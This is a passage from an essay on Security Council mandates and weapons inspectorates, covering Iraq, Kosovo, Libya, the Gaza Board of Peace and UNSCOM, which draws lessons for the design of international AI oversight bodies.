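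Attorney-General Goldsmith also set out the objections. By asking for reports "for assessment", the Council seemed to reserve the judgement of how serious a breach was. Its members had also agreed to meet to secure international peace and security, the Council's main responsibility under the Charter, so it would be odd if their views made no difference. Goldsmith observed that if no further decision was needed, states could go to war against the wishes of an overwhelming majority of the Council. The evidence that France had knowingly accepted that no further decision was needed was also thin, consisting of American assurances and a couple of telegrams about private negotiations.

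Many academic lawyers rejected the argument at an earlier step, because they did not accept that a lapsed permission could revive. The 1990 coalition had finished its work in Kuwait, and in the last paragraph of resolution 687 the Council committed to taking any further steps itself. British lawyers could reply that the UN's legal counsel had supported a version of the revival argument in 1992. But that opinion left the Council to judge whether Iraq had broken the ceasefire, so it gave little help to governments that wanted to act while the Council was divided.

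Goldsmith had not found the argument convincing at first. In November 2002 he was pessimistic about the legality of a war without another resolution, and in January he drafted advice that resolution 1441 was not enough by itself. He then heard about the negotiations from Britain's ambassador to the UN and from American officials in Washington. In his advice of 7 March he wrote that another resolution would be the safest course, but that there was a "reasonable case" for doing without one, though a court might well disagree.

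The head of the armed forces and the government's senior civil service lawyer then asked him for a clear answer. On 13 March he concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful. Four days later he told Parliament that the authority came from the combined effect of the three resolutions, as reported in The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq*. The cabinet received this public answer but not his earlier advice, which set out the arguments on both sides.

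The legal case still needed proof that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity. Goldsmith had advised that the weapons inspectors' views would be highly significant on this question. On 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq was in further material breach, and Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". Neither letter mentions the inspectors, and the Iraq Inquiry found it unclear what evidence Blair had relied on. An argument based on the Security Council's authority therefore depended for its last factual step on the opinion of Blair, who was about to go to war.

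### The second resolution

While the lawyers worked, the British government sought a vote that would have made the revival argument much easier to defend. On 31 January 2003, Bush agreed to seek a second resolution, mainly to help Blair, and made clear that the military campaign could begin around 10 March. The United Kingdom, the United States and Spain proposed a text on 24 February, found little support, and circulated a revised one on 7 March.

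The sponsors worded the revised draft so that Iraq would fail its final opportunity by default unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. The United States or the United Kingdom could probably have vetoed any resolution stating that conclusion. If the Council had adopted the draft, a majority satisfied with Iraq's conduct might therefore have been unable to give that view legal effect.

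France and Russia announced that they would block a resolution authorising force. The sponsors lobbied Chile, Mexico, Angola, Cameroon and Guinea, but struggled to reach even the nine votes they needed. On 12 March Blair and Straw concluded that they had no chance of a majority and gave up the attempt. The invasion began about a week later.

Britain needed the vote more than the United States did. Straw told his American counterpart, Colin Powell, that British support for a war without a second resolution was "very low". According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British embassy in Washington reported that only British problems were likely to affect the American timetable, and that the United States was making every effort at the UN for this reason. A strong state may therefore seek approval for the sake of an ally whose voters want it, even if its own voters do not. Britain went to war without approval,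 and the Council lost the influence it had gained from British politics.

The Iraq Inquiry took no position on whether the war was legal, since only a court could settle that, but it found the way the government had reached its legal view "far from satisfactory". Blair and Straw had blamed France for the deadlock and said they were upholding the Council's authority. The inquiry concluded that Britain had undermined that authority, because most members did not support military action. It also found that diplomatic options remained, so the war was not a last resort.

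A Dutch commission led by the retired Supreme Court judge Willibrord Davids went further, concluding that nobody could reasonably read resolution 1441 as permission for individual states to use force. DW's *Dutch Iraq inquiry* (2010) covers its report. The resolutions of the 1990s gave no mandate either, according to the findings reproduced in *Commissie van onderzoek besluitvorming Irak*. The Dutch government had supported the war politically, though it sent no troops to the invasion, and had argued that a second resolution was desirable but legally unnecessary. The British government had read the same text in a similar way. Inquiries in both countries criticised how their governments had handled the law, but neither reported until years after the invasion.

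### Kosovo and the claim of implied support

NATO had gone to war without the Council's authorisation four years before the invasion of Iraq. In 1998 Serbian and Yugoslav forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, and many civilians fled. The Council responded with three resolutions under Chapter VII. It banned arms sales to Yugoslavia in resolution 1160. In resolution 1199 it demanded a ceasefire and said it would consider further action if the parties did not comply. In resolution 1203 it endorsed an agreement to send international monitors. None of these resolutions authorised an attack, and NATO governments expected Russia to veto any that did.

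NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999. Its members never agreed on one legal justification. The British government relied on a right to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe, a doctrine that the Attorney-General still called controversial in 2003. Other supporters of the campaign argued that the Council had implied its support by declaring the crisis a threat to peace and making demands that Yugoslavia ignored. In their view, NATO was only enforcing what the Council wanted.

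Supporters also pointed to the Council's later votes. Two days after the bombing began, Russia and its co-sponsors asked the Council to demand an end to it, and lost by twelve votes to three. Seven of the twelve votes against came from countries outside NATO, including Argentina, Brazil and Malaysia. In June the Council adopted resolution 1244, which placed Kosovo under UN administration, and some lawyers took the resolution as approval of the bombing after the fact.

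The seven votes are good evidence that governments outside NATO tolerated the campaign, but a Council that declines to condemn a war has not authorised it. If a failed condemnation counted as authorisation, each permanent member could authorise its own wars by vetoing criticism of them. Resolution 1244 dealt with the government of Kosovo after the war, and members could vote for it without approving of how the war began.

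The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, chaired by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham, concluded in 2000 that NATO's bombing campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the commission thought it was justified because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed Kosovo's Albanian majority from oppression. This verdict keeps the rule intact while excusing those who broke it. However, someone has to decide which breaches to excuse, and a powerful state will usually want its own excused.

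British ministers went to war over Kosovo in 1999 on advice that the legal case was "no more than reasonably arguable". In 2003, when Goldsmith had to decide how strong the legal case for war in Iraq needed to be, he looked at earlier practice, including Kosovo. He told the Iraq Inquiry that he had not instinctively favoured such a low standard but had followed the precedent. The British government had thus used the exception it made in 1999 to help judge the case for Iraq, although the Iraq war had a different legal basis and far less international support.

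### Libya: from protecting civilians to removing a government

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969. By mid-March his forces were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and the Arab League had asked the Council for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council adopted resolution 1973, authorising "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and the areas where they lived. Ten members voted in favour, while Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

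The Council had written a narrower mandate than in 1990. It limited the purpose to protecting civilians and excluded a foreign occupation force. But it set no end date, and it did not specify whether states could protect civilians by destroying the army that threatened them or by helping the rebels win.

The first air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi. NATO took command at the end of March and then hit command centres and government forces across the country, while France dropped weapons to rebels. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. They added that they could not imagine Libya's future with him in power, and that NATO should continue operations as long as he stayed. Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October after NATO aircraft struck his convoy, and the operation ended eleven days later.

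NATO said in its defence that it had attacked military targets to protect civilians. It had said in April that it would continue until attacks on civilians stopped, government troops returned to their bases and aid could enter freely. On this view, a government that kept shelling its cities endangered civilians wherever its forces were, and NATO had to strike commanders as well as guns. The defence is strongest for the first weeks around Benghazi. By the autumn, rebels were besieging government troops in Gaddafi's home town of Sirte. The rebels' advance also endangered civilians there, but NATO still attacked only government forces. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change.

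Members of the Council reacted before the war in Libya was over. South Africa had voted for resolution 1973, but by June its president was complaining that NATO had misused it. In October Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the Syrian government's violence against protesters and mentioned possible sanctions, but did not authorise force. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from events in Libya. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained, and Brazil soon proposed stricter rules for supervising mandates to use force.

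Russia had other reasons to protect Syria, an ally that bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval facility. At the next vote, in February 2012, the sponsors' text stated that nothing in it authorised force. India and South Africa voted for it, but Russia and China still vetoed it. The Libyan war therefore seems to explain the hesitation of India and South Africa better than it explains the vetoes. NATO had lost some of the trust of countries that were willing to be persuaded, and had given Russia a respectable argument for vetoes it might have cast anyway.

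### Russia's use of the precedents

Russia had objected to the Kosovo war in 1999 and to Western recognition of Kosovo's independence in February 2008. That August it sent troops deep into Georgia after fighting in the breakaway region of South Ossetia. It described the operation as self-defence and protection for its citizens and peacekeepers. Russia then recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region, as independent states. President Dmitry Medvedev argued that nobody could tell people there that what was good for Kosovo's Albanians was not good for them.

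President Vladimir Putin brought up Kosovo again in March 2014, after Russian troops had taken control of Crimea and the authorities there had held a referendum on leaving Ukraine. He called Kosovo a precedent that Western countries had created themselves, and quoted the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which had found in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law. His comparison left out that Kosovo had spent almost nine years under UN administration before it declared independence, that no NATO member annexed it, and that the court had avoided ruling on whether Kosovo had a right to secede.

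On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin said that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Council's approval, that the United States had invaded Iraq without legal grounds, and that Western states had distorted the Council's decisions on Libya. He then claimed self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Although accusing others of breaking the rules does not make an invasion lawful, it could still help Putin with governments that disliked the invasion but resented being lectured about it.

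No one can know whether Russia would have stayed out of Georgia or Ukraine if NATO had respected the Council more carefully. Many historians think Russia's security aims and ambitions in neighbouring countries are enough to explain its actions. The effect of NATO's precedents on other governments is also hard to isolate. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly, where all members have a vote and none has a veto, condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. The precedents did not persuade many governments that Russia was right, though they may have made some less willing to punish it.

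### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela's air defences, fought their way into President Nicolás Maduro's compound and took him and his wife out of the country. Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries' Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* reports that Venezuela's interior minister put the deaths at 100 or more. The University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human rights* notes that the Security Council had not authorised the operation, and there is no sign that the United States asked it to. UN News (2026) reported that the American representative told the Council this was a law-enforcement operation based on long-standing indictments, and cited the American capture of Panama's ruler Manuel Noriega as a precedent. Venezuela called it an armed attack.

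The label matters because a police operation would not seem to require the Council's permission. But the label fits poorly with the bombing and with President Trump's announcement that the United States would "run the country" for a time, which Guterres (2026) quoted in remarks to the Council. The Council had held two meetings on the crisis in late 2025 at Venezuela's request, and held an emergency meeting on 5 January at Colombia's request. About a month after the raid, no member had proposed a resolution or any other formal response, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The United States would have vetoed any resolution that condemned the raid.

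The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 10 March the American ambassador sent the Council a letter describing the attacks as necessary and proportionate self-defence, including the collective self-defence of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). He also accused Iran of refusing to negotiate in good faith and reserved the right to take further action (Waltz, 2026). The United States had also bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and five days later it similarly reported this as collective self-defence (US Mission to the United Nations, 2025, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*).

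A government that calls its attack self-defence must report it to the Council immediately but does not need the Council's consent. International law limits what counts as self-defence, at least on paper. In 2003 the Attorney-General advised that it recognised no right to use force against a danger that might arise in the future, although the American government was arguing for such a right. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, an assessment of the 2026 letter by a writer who had helped to draft such letters, rejected the American case.

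The United States has sought Council mandates for some operations and acted without them in others since 1989, so the lobbying of 1990, the failed attempt of 2003 and the letters of 2026 do not show a steady decline. It invaded Panama without authorisation in December 1989, less than a year before it lobbied hard for resolution 678. In November 2025, between its two attacks on Iran, it went to the Council for a mandate in Gaza. The choice may depend on how much help it needs from other countries. Driving an army out of Kuwait required bases, troops and money from many countries, whereas a raid on Caracas required almost none.

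### What a handful of cases can prove

The Iraq case is enough to show that a government can rely on a permission more than twelve years after receiving it, and the Libya case shows that governments can use a mandate with a stated purpose to support a much larger purpose. The British documents are especially valuable because they record how officials reasoned before they knew how the war would end. A collection of cases like this cannot show how often states stretch their mandates, because historians write about the mandates that caused trouble and pay less attention to operations that stayed within their limits. Governments that dropped a plan because they expected a refusal may have left no public record of it.

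The Security Council did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003, but going to war without a new resolution still had consequences. In 1991 other countries paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the Gulf War cost the United States. In 2003 the American government had far fewer partners and paid for most of the war itself. Turkey's parliament also failed to approve the passage of American troops on 1 March 2003, which closed a planned northern front. The missing resolution was only one of several reasons for that vote, since many Turks opposed the war on other grounds. The American military had expected to be ready in mid-February, but the invasion began on 20 March. The search for Council votes may have caused some of that delay, though military preparations took time as well.

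In Syria the delay was much longer. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas in August 2013, and the United States prepared to strike without Council approval, which Russia would have vetoed. The British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part, after a debate in which the lack of UN approval was a major issue. President Barack Obama then asked Congress for support that he seemed unlikely to get. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and the Council endorsed the plan in September. American forces did strike Syria over chemical weapons in April 2017, still without Council authorisation. The lack of approval had helped prevent a strike in 2013 by influencing a parliament and public opinion, with memories of Iraq adding to the doubts, and it could not have done so if the planned attack had been secret.

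An AI body would probably authorise smaller measures than war, such as cutting off a country's chip supplies or inspecting its data centres. Its members would still have to settle when an authorisation expires, who declares a breach and what happens if they cannot agree, because the disputes over Iraq arose from leaving those questions open. Even a temporary obstacle could help, since a delay of three and a half years, as in the Syrian case, would cover several generations of frontier models. But such a delay might be harder to impose on AI development, because a training run does not depend on a vote in a foreign parliament and is easier to hide than a bombing campaign.

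## The Board of Peace for Gaza: a mandate given to a body the Security Council does not control

The Security Council gave its mandates for Iraq and Libya to states, but in November 2025 it gave one for Gaza to the Board of Peace, an organisation that barely existed. The Board, chaired by President Trump, received authority to supervise the government of Gaza and to raise an armed force there. The Council limited the mandate to two years and asked for regular reports, but it let others decide the Board's membership and rules.

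The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled the territory, attacked Israel. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025 under a twenty-point plan that Trump presented in September. Under the plan, Palestinian technocrats would run daily services while the Board supervised them and handled the money for rebuilding. An international force would help disarm Hamas, and Israeli troops would withdraw in stages. The Palestinian Authority, which administers parts of the West Bank, would take over Gaza once it had reformed.

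### Why Washington needed a resolution

The Trump administration disliked the UN and was reluctant to seek a mandate from it. It did so because many of the countries it had asked for troops insisted on one, according to Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025). Without a mandate, critics could have called the mission an occupation run by Israel's closest ally. Lawyers might have agreed, since foreign troops who control a territory without consent or the Council's authority can count as an occupying army. The law does not allow an occupier to remake a territory's government and economy, which is roughly what the plan proposed.

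The Palestinian Authority could have invited the force instead, but that would have implied that Palestine was a sovereign state, which Israel and the United States did not accept. A government can also withdraw an invitation, as Egypt did in 1967 when it sent away a UN force shortly before the Six-Day War.

The United States therefore had a weak outside option in Gaza. Although it could bomb Iran and notify the Security Council by letter afterwards, it could not make Indonesia or Morocco send soldiers to Gaza. Under the bargaining model described earlier, a state that needs approval this much should accept demanding conditions.

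### How the resolution passed

The other members won few conditions, partly because they had little time. China's ambassador complained that the Council had to vote less than two weeks after seeing the text, and that the United States had not answered repeated requests for details, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025). Russia circulated a rival draft that would have placed the force within the UN's usual peacekeeping arrangements. The United States then produced a joint statement of support for its text from Egypt, Indonesia, Jordan, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Palestinian Authority welcomed the statement, and Russia dropped its draft.

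On 17 November the Council adopted resolution 2803 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Several governments voted yes but objected to important parts of it. Pakistan wanted clearer mandates for the Board and the force, Somalia regretted that the text did not mention a two-state solution, and Sierra Leone said that the Council could not make the Palestinians' right to self-determination conditional.

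Russia's ambassador spoke of "arm-twisting in capitals" but gave no examples. The speeches suggest that members were influenced more by fear that delay would restart the war. The bargaining model leaves this out because it includes the harm refusal would do to the powerful state but not the harm to the other members. The United States badly needed approval in November 2025, but the other members thought that withholding it could lead to thousands of deaths.

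Other governments did win some changes. Pakistan's ambassador thanked the Americans for accepting suggestions, including one for reports to the Council. Arab governments secured a mention of Palestinian statehood, though only a statement that conditions for it "may finally be in place" after reforms.

### What the Council left open

In *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, the UN Security Council welcomed the Board as "a transitional administration with international legal personality", meaning it could hold rights and make agreements under international law. The resolution authorised the Board and participating states to supervise Gaza's administration, rebuild the territory, coordinate aid and manage movement across its borders. They could also take on "any such additional tasks as may be necessary" to carry out Trump's plan. The international force could use "all necessary measures", under a commander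 acceptable to the Board.

The Council did not settle who would sit on the Board, how it would make decisions or who could overrule it. Trump's plan, which the Council attached as an annex, named him as chairman and Tony Blair as a member. The Council also did not decide who would judge whether the Palestinian Authority had reformed enough to take over. Chatham House expected that the United States, the Board and, to some extent, Israel would judge this in practice.

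The legal basis was also vague. When the Council uses its binding powers, it usually finds a threat to international peace and writes that it is "acting under Chapter VII". In the Gaza resolution, it found a threat to "regional peace" and omitted that phrase, apparently because a government in the region did not want a clear precedent. Chatham House concludes that the Council used Chapter VII anyway, because it could not otherwise have authorised force. Just Security's *Follow the Law, Not the Plan* (2026) finds the question less clear, and argues that any such authority covers the Board and the international force but not the Israeli troops in Gaza.

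The status of the annex mattered within months. Algeria's ambassador called it an integral part of the resolution, but the Council had not written that. Under the annexed plan, aid would enter Gaza through "the United Nations and its agencies". In July 2026, according to TASS's *Board of Peace rules out future UNRWA activities in Gaza*, the Board announced that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, "has no place in the new Gaza". The Council had made no such decision. The Board could reply that the Council, in the resolution itself, required only that aid go through "cooperating organizations", which leaves open which ones cooperate.

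### The charter of January 2026

Two months after the vote, Trump invited dozens of leaders to join the Board and sent them a charter, which The Times of Israel published (Magid, 2026, *Full text*). The charter never mentions Gaza, and its first article describes an organisation that promotes peace "in areas affected or threatened by conflict".

The charter names Donald J. Trump as chairman, without a term, and separately as the first representative of the United States. RNZ (2026) reported that an American official confirmed he could remain chairman after leaving the White House, while a later president could appoint a different representative. He chooses his own successor and can be replaced only if he resigns or if the Executive Board, a smaller group that directs the Board's work, unanimously finds him incapacitated. He selects the Executive Board's members and can remove them. The first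 members included his secretary of state, special envoy and son-in-law.

Each member state has one vote, and decisions need both a majority and the chairman's approval. He can veto the Executive Board's decisions at any time and issue directives in the Board of Peace's name. If members disagree about what the charter means, he is "the final authority". Changing the articles that give him most of these powers requires the members' unanimous agreement and his confirmation.

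States can join only at the chairman's invitation, for terms of up to three years that he may renew. The limit does not apply to a state that pays more than $1 billion in cash during the charter's first year. Joining has no minimum fee, as the White House said, but JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) points out that payment is the only way to keep a seat beyond three years without the chairman's renewal. The chairman may still remove any member unless two-thirds of the members object, and the charter makes no exception for those that have paid.

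| | Under resolution 2803 | Under the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Gaza | Any area affected or threatened by conflict |
| End | 31 December 2027 | The end of each odd-numbered year, unless the chairman renews the Board, or earlier if he dissolves it |
| Who can extend it | The Security Council, with nine votes and no veto | The chairman |
| Reports | From the Board to the Council every six months | From the Executive Board to member states every three months |

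Hindustan Times' *What is Donald Trump's 'Board of Peace'?* lists 28 member countries as of July 2026. All eight governments behind the joint statement had joined, but only two of the thirteen states that voted for resolution 2803, the United States and Pakistan, had done so. Britain and France had said they would not join, and China and Russia had not joined. Most of the governments that authorised the Board therefore have no vote in it, although they might have had little influence as members.

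Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, told senators in January that the Board would not replace the UN and that Gaza was its "primary and sole focus" for the moment (Del Valle, 2026, *US seeks to quell fears*). The Security Council's authorisation covers only Gaza. Elsewhere the Board would need the consent of the states concerned or a new resolution, as the Arab Center Washington DC's *International Law and the Trump Board of Peace Charter* explains. The Council's past endorsement could still give the Board credibility in other conflicts.

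### The limits the Council kept

The Board delivered its first report in May 2026 and its second on 17 November. *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* (Cornwell, 2026) describes the second as twelve pages long and critical of both Israel and Hamas. The Board criticised Israel for continuing its strikes, restricting supplies and keeping out the Palestinian committee that was supposed to run Gaza. It also asked the Security Council to fully support the plan, according to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza* (2026).

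These reports criticize Israel, a close American ally and a member of the Board, so they are more candid than one would expect from a mouthpiece. But the Board chooses what to include, and the Council has no inspectors or auditors of its own to check them. Criticism of Israel and Hamas also gives the Council little information about how the Board spends its money or makes decisions.

The end date is a stronger limit, and one that resolution 678 lacked. The Board's authority ends on that date unless the Council renews it, and China, Russia, France or Britain could veto the renewal. However, the United States could veto any attempt to end the mandate early.

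Under the charter, Trump must also decide by 21 November 2027 whether the Board continues. He could renew it while the Council is still debating the mandate, or after the Council has refused to extend it. If the Council refused, the Board would continue without its UN authority in Gaza, and its members would have to decide what they still wanted from it.

### An uncertain legal status

Trump recognised the Board in an executive order as a public international organisation, a body made up of states. In June 2026 Rubio told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration would turn it into an international nongovernmental organisation. *Board Up Donald Trump's Failed Board of Peace* (Hassan, 2026) notes that the announcement came less than six months after the order. JURIST reports that Rubio also limited congressional oversight to the American contribution, which would exclude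 money from the Gulf states.

In August two senior House Democrats were still asking whether the Board was public or private, according to JNS's *Need to answer questions about Board of Peace* (2026). JURIST argues that the Council's authorisation would survive a change in the Board's legal form, but this is open to doubt because the Council welcomed an administration with international legal personality, and nongovernmental organisations usually get their legal status from national law. A government that disliked the Board could argue that the converted organisation was no longer the one the Council had authorised. The Council could settle the matter with a new resolution, but only if the United States accepted it.

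### Money and troops

At the Board's first formal meeting, on 19 February 2026, Trump promised $10 billion from the United States and announced $7 billion from other members, according to The Media Line's *'More Like a Private Club'* (2026). Estimates for rebuilding Gaza run as high as $70 billion. Much less had arrived by August. Morocco and the United Arab Emirates had transferred more than $100 million, JNS reports, while the State Department had withdrawn a planned $50 million transfer after questions from Congress.

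In resolution 2803, the Council called on the World Bank to help set up a trust fund for Gaza that donors would govern. Donations have instead gone into an account at JPMorgan, according to Semafor's *State Department pressed on Board of Peace oversight*. This may not breach the resolution, because the Council only "called upon" the World Bank, but it leaves donors without the control over their money that the Council intended. Under the charter, the Executive Board sets the financial controls, and the chairman can veto its decisions.

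The force is also far behind its plans. Board officials planned for 20,000 troops, but by July Israel had approved 200 for a trial near the southern city of Rafah. On 29 November Israel signed an agreement allowing a first deployment, which Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes as limited to disarming Hamas. Morocco, Kosovo and Albania have agreements with the Board to take part, according to Republic World's *Board of Peace Envoy Mladenov Urges Israel to Halt 'Unnecessary' Gaza Strikes*. People briefed on the plan expected the first soldiers as soon as January 2027, according to HeadTopics' *Board of Peace briefs Trump and UN on Gaza ceasefire* (2026).

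The Board has made some progress. On 30 July, Palestinian factions accepted its plan for giving up their weapons under independent checks. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's senior official for Gaza, told the Council on 30 November that the hostages had returned, major military operations had decreased and more aid was arriving, according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*. But Mint's *Trump's Board of Peace Warns Gaza Ceasefire Could Collapse* reports that the UN human rights office, citing Gaza's health ministry, said Israeli strikes had killed more than 1,600 Palestinians since the ceasefire. The Palestinian committee was still waiting for Israel's permission to enter the territory.

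### The case for voting yes

Supporters of the resolution saw the alternative as a return to war. The ceasefire was five weeks old, and countries would not send troops without a mandate. Panama's ambassador said the perfect was the enemy of the good. Slovenia and Denmark gave weight to the region's wishes. Algeria, which had negotiated for the Arab states, said the text included some of its amendments. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, asked whether Council members could be "more righteous in this cause" than the people who would have to live with the result.

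No rival plan could have passed, since the United States could have vetoed Russia's draft. A mission without American support would also have had little influence over Israel. Slovenia's ambassador argued that the Council was taking on a supervisory role by adopting the resolution. If the Council had rejected it and the United States had still somehow found partners, the Board might have operated without a deadline or any duty to report.

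This is a good argument for authorising something quickly, but a weaker one for authorising a board before anyone had written its rules. Members could have asked for the charter first, or authorised the force at once and the Board later. A year after the vote the force had still not deployed, so a few more weeks of negotiation would probably have done little harm. Nobody could be sure of that in November 2025, and the Palestinian Authority itself wanted the resolution.

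### Can the Council hand over its powers?

Many lawyers hold that the Council may let others use its powers only if it keeps effective oversight. Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect?*, contrasts the Board, which is not a UN body, with the UN administrations that governed Kosovo and East Timor from 1999 and answered to the Secretary-General and the Council. Southey finds no precedent for a transitional administration led by the head of state of a permanent member.

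The Council has often delegated with little oversight, which weakens this objection. The Board is under tighter control than the coalition that fought Iraq under resolution 678. However, oversight matters more for the Board because its task is longer and broader. The coalition's main task was to expel an army from Kuwait, whereas the Board supervises the government of about two million people who have no vote in it and no court in which to challenge it.

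No court automatically reviews the Council's resolutions, so the legal dispute may never get a binding answer. A doubtful mandate can still weaken a body, because governments that doubt it can stay away. The Council "called upon" states to support the Board and recognise its acts, which, according to Just Security, leaves them free to withhold troops and money. Only five states had reportedly pledged troops by May 2026.

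### Capture, bypass or consent

The United States did not bypass the Council over Gaza, because it asked for approval and got it. It did not capture the Council either, because China and Russia could have vetoed the resolution and can still veto its renewal, and the other members can refuse the next American request.

One man controls the Board, but it fits the definition of capture poorly because its charter openly gives him that control. Enzo Cannizzaro, a professor of international law in Rome, told The Media Line that the Board resembled "a private club" more than an international organisation. Control also belongs to the chairman personally rather than to a state. The difference hardly matters while Trump is president, but a later American government could be outvoted or overruled in an organisation the United States founded.

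The Council's role is best described as consent, although its members consented before they knew the Board's rules and could not withdraw their consent for two years without American agreement. Their consent made the Board appear more legitimate but gave the Council no control over it. Only Trump could overrule the Board's officials, who briefed him and the Council separately on 30 November, according to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026).

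Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a model causes a serious accident and the Council hurriedly authorises a temporary board to inspect large data centres. One permanent member has most of the experts and offers to pay, so the others let it write the rules after the board is authorised. That state could then choose the inspectors, decide which training runs counted as dangerous and report on its own work. It could also veto any attempt to change the arrangement before the mandate expired. An AI body founded by treaty could make the same mistake by handing its technical work to an outside institute that one member runs.

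The comparison is limited because the people of Gaza could not veto the Board, while China could veto an American-run inspectorate with powers over Chinese laboratories, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese one. A delegated inspectorate would be easier to create if its powers covered only countries without a veto. It would also need physical access. A year after the Council authorised the Board to supervise Gaza's administration, Israel was still keeping that administration out of Gaza.

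## Weapons inspectorates under pressure from one state

Weapons inspectorates are the closest precedent for checking AI development, since inspectors have to enter places that a government would rather keep closed and report what they find. They have often depended on a few powerful states for the aircraft, laboratories, trained staff and secret information they need. Since 1991 the United States has equipped inspectors, spied through them, forced out the head of one inspectorate and gone to war while another was asking for more time.

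### UNSCOM and its American equipment

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA did the same for Iraq's nuclear programme. UNSCOM's first head, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, recalled in *Yale-UN Oral History* (2000) that he had expected a quick technical job, because Iraq could sell its oil again once it had given up the weapons. Within a couple of months he knew that Iraqi officials were lying. When inspectors chased a convoy of trucks leaving a suspected nuclear site, Iraqi guards opened fire.

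UNSCOM now had to find what Iraq was hiding, and other governments owned the best tools for that. It leased a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, from the United States, with an American pilot formally under UNSCOM's command. Analysts searched the photographs for oddities, such as a new ventilation system on a factory roof, and helicopter crews then took a closer look. About nine in ten of these sites turned out to be harmless. Foreign intelligence services also supplied tips. Governments lent and paid most of the staff, according to a later plan by the United Nations (2000).

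When individual members of the Security Council pressed him, Ekeus listened to their advice but told them that only a joint decision by the Council could bind him. Since the five permanent members rarely agreed about Iraq, this rule gave him a good deal of freedom, much as principal-agent theory would predict. It protected his decisions, but did not help him find out what was inside the equipment he had borrowed.

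UNSCOM used cameras to monitor distant factories and research sites, eventually more than 300. At first inspectors drove out to collect tapes of the pictures and of each site's electricity use. From March 1996 radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the technicians who built the relays were American intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications. American officials told neither Ekeus nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler, although the CIA reportedly informed their American deputy. One official said the United States had not wanted its access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. Officials had considered how much discovery would damage arms control, but thought discovery unlikely.

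Gellman relied on government documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed an extra antenna. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it.

The American government did admit to a separate operation, known to UNSCOM's leaders, in which scanners picked up radio messages that Iraqi security forces used to hide weapons. The same forces guarded Saddam Hussein. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials called this extra intelligence a by-product. One official told CBS News that none of the intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to change Iraq's regime. But officials conceded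 to Time that the recordings could give modest help in tracking Saddam's guards and picking bombing targets. Even if Gellman's sources were wrong about the antennas, the United States had therefore used an inspectorate's access for purposes outside its mandate.

In 2002 Ekeus accused the United States of trying to steer inspections. He said there had been attempts to provoke crises that could justify military action, and that at other times American officials had pressed teams to call off tough searches because Washington no longer wanted a confrontation. He added that Russia and others had also tried to manipulate UNSCOM, and that the pressure on him had failed, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002). He was unclear about which incidents dated from his own time and which from Butler's, according to The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

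On 15 December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain began bombing within hours, without a new decision by the Council. UNSCOM never returned. The spying reports appeared in January, and in February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, so the reports did not start the breakdown. But they gave evidence for an accusation that the American government had dismissed as Iraqi propaganda, and made it harder for UNSCOM's defenders to ask for its return.

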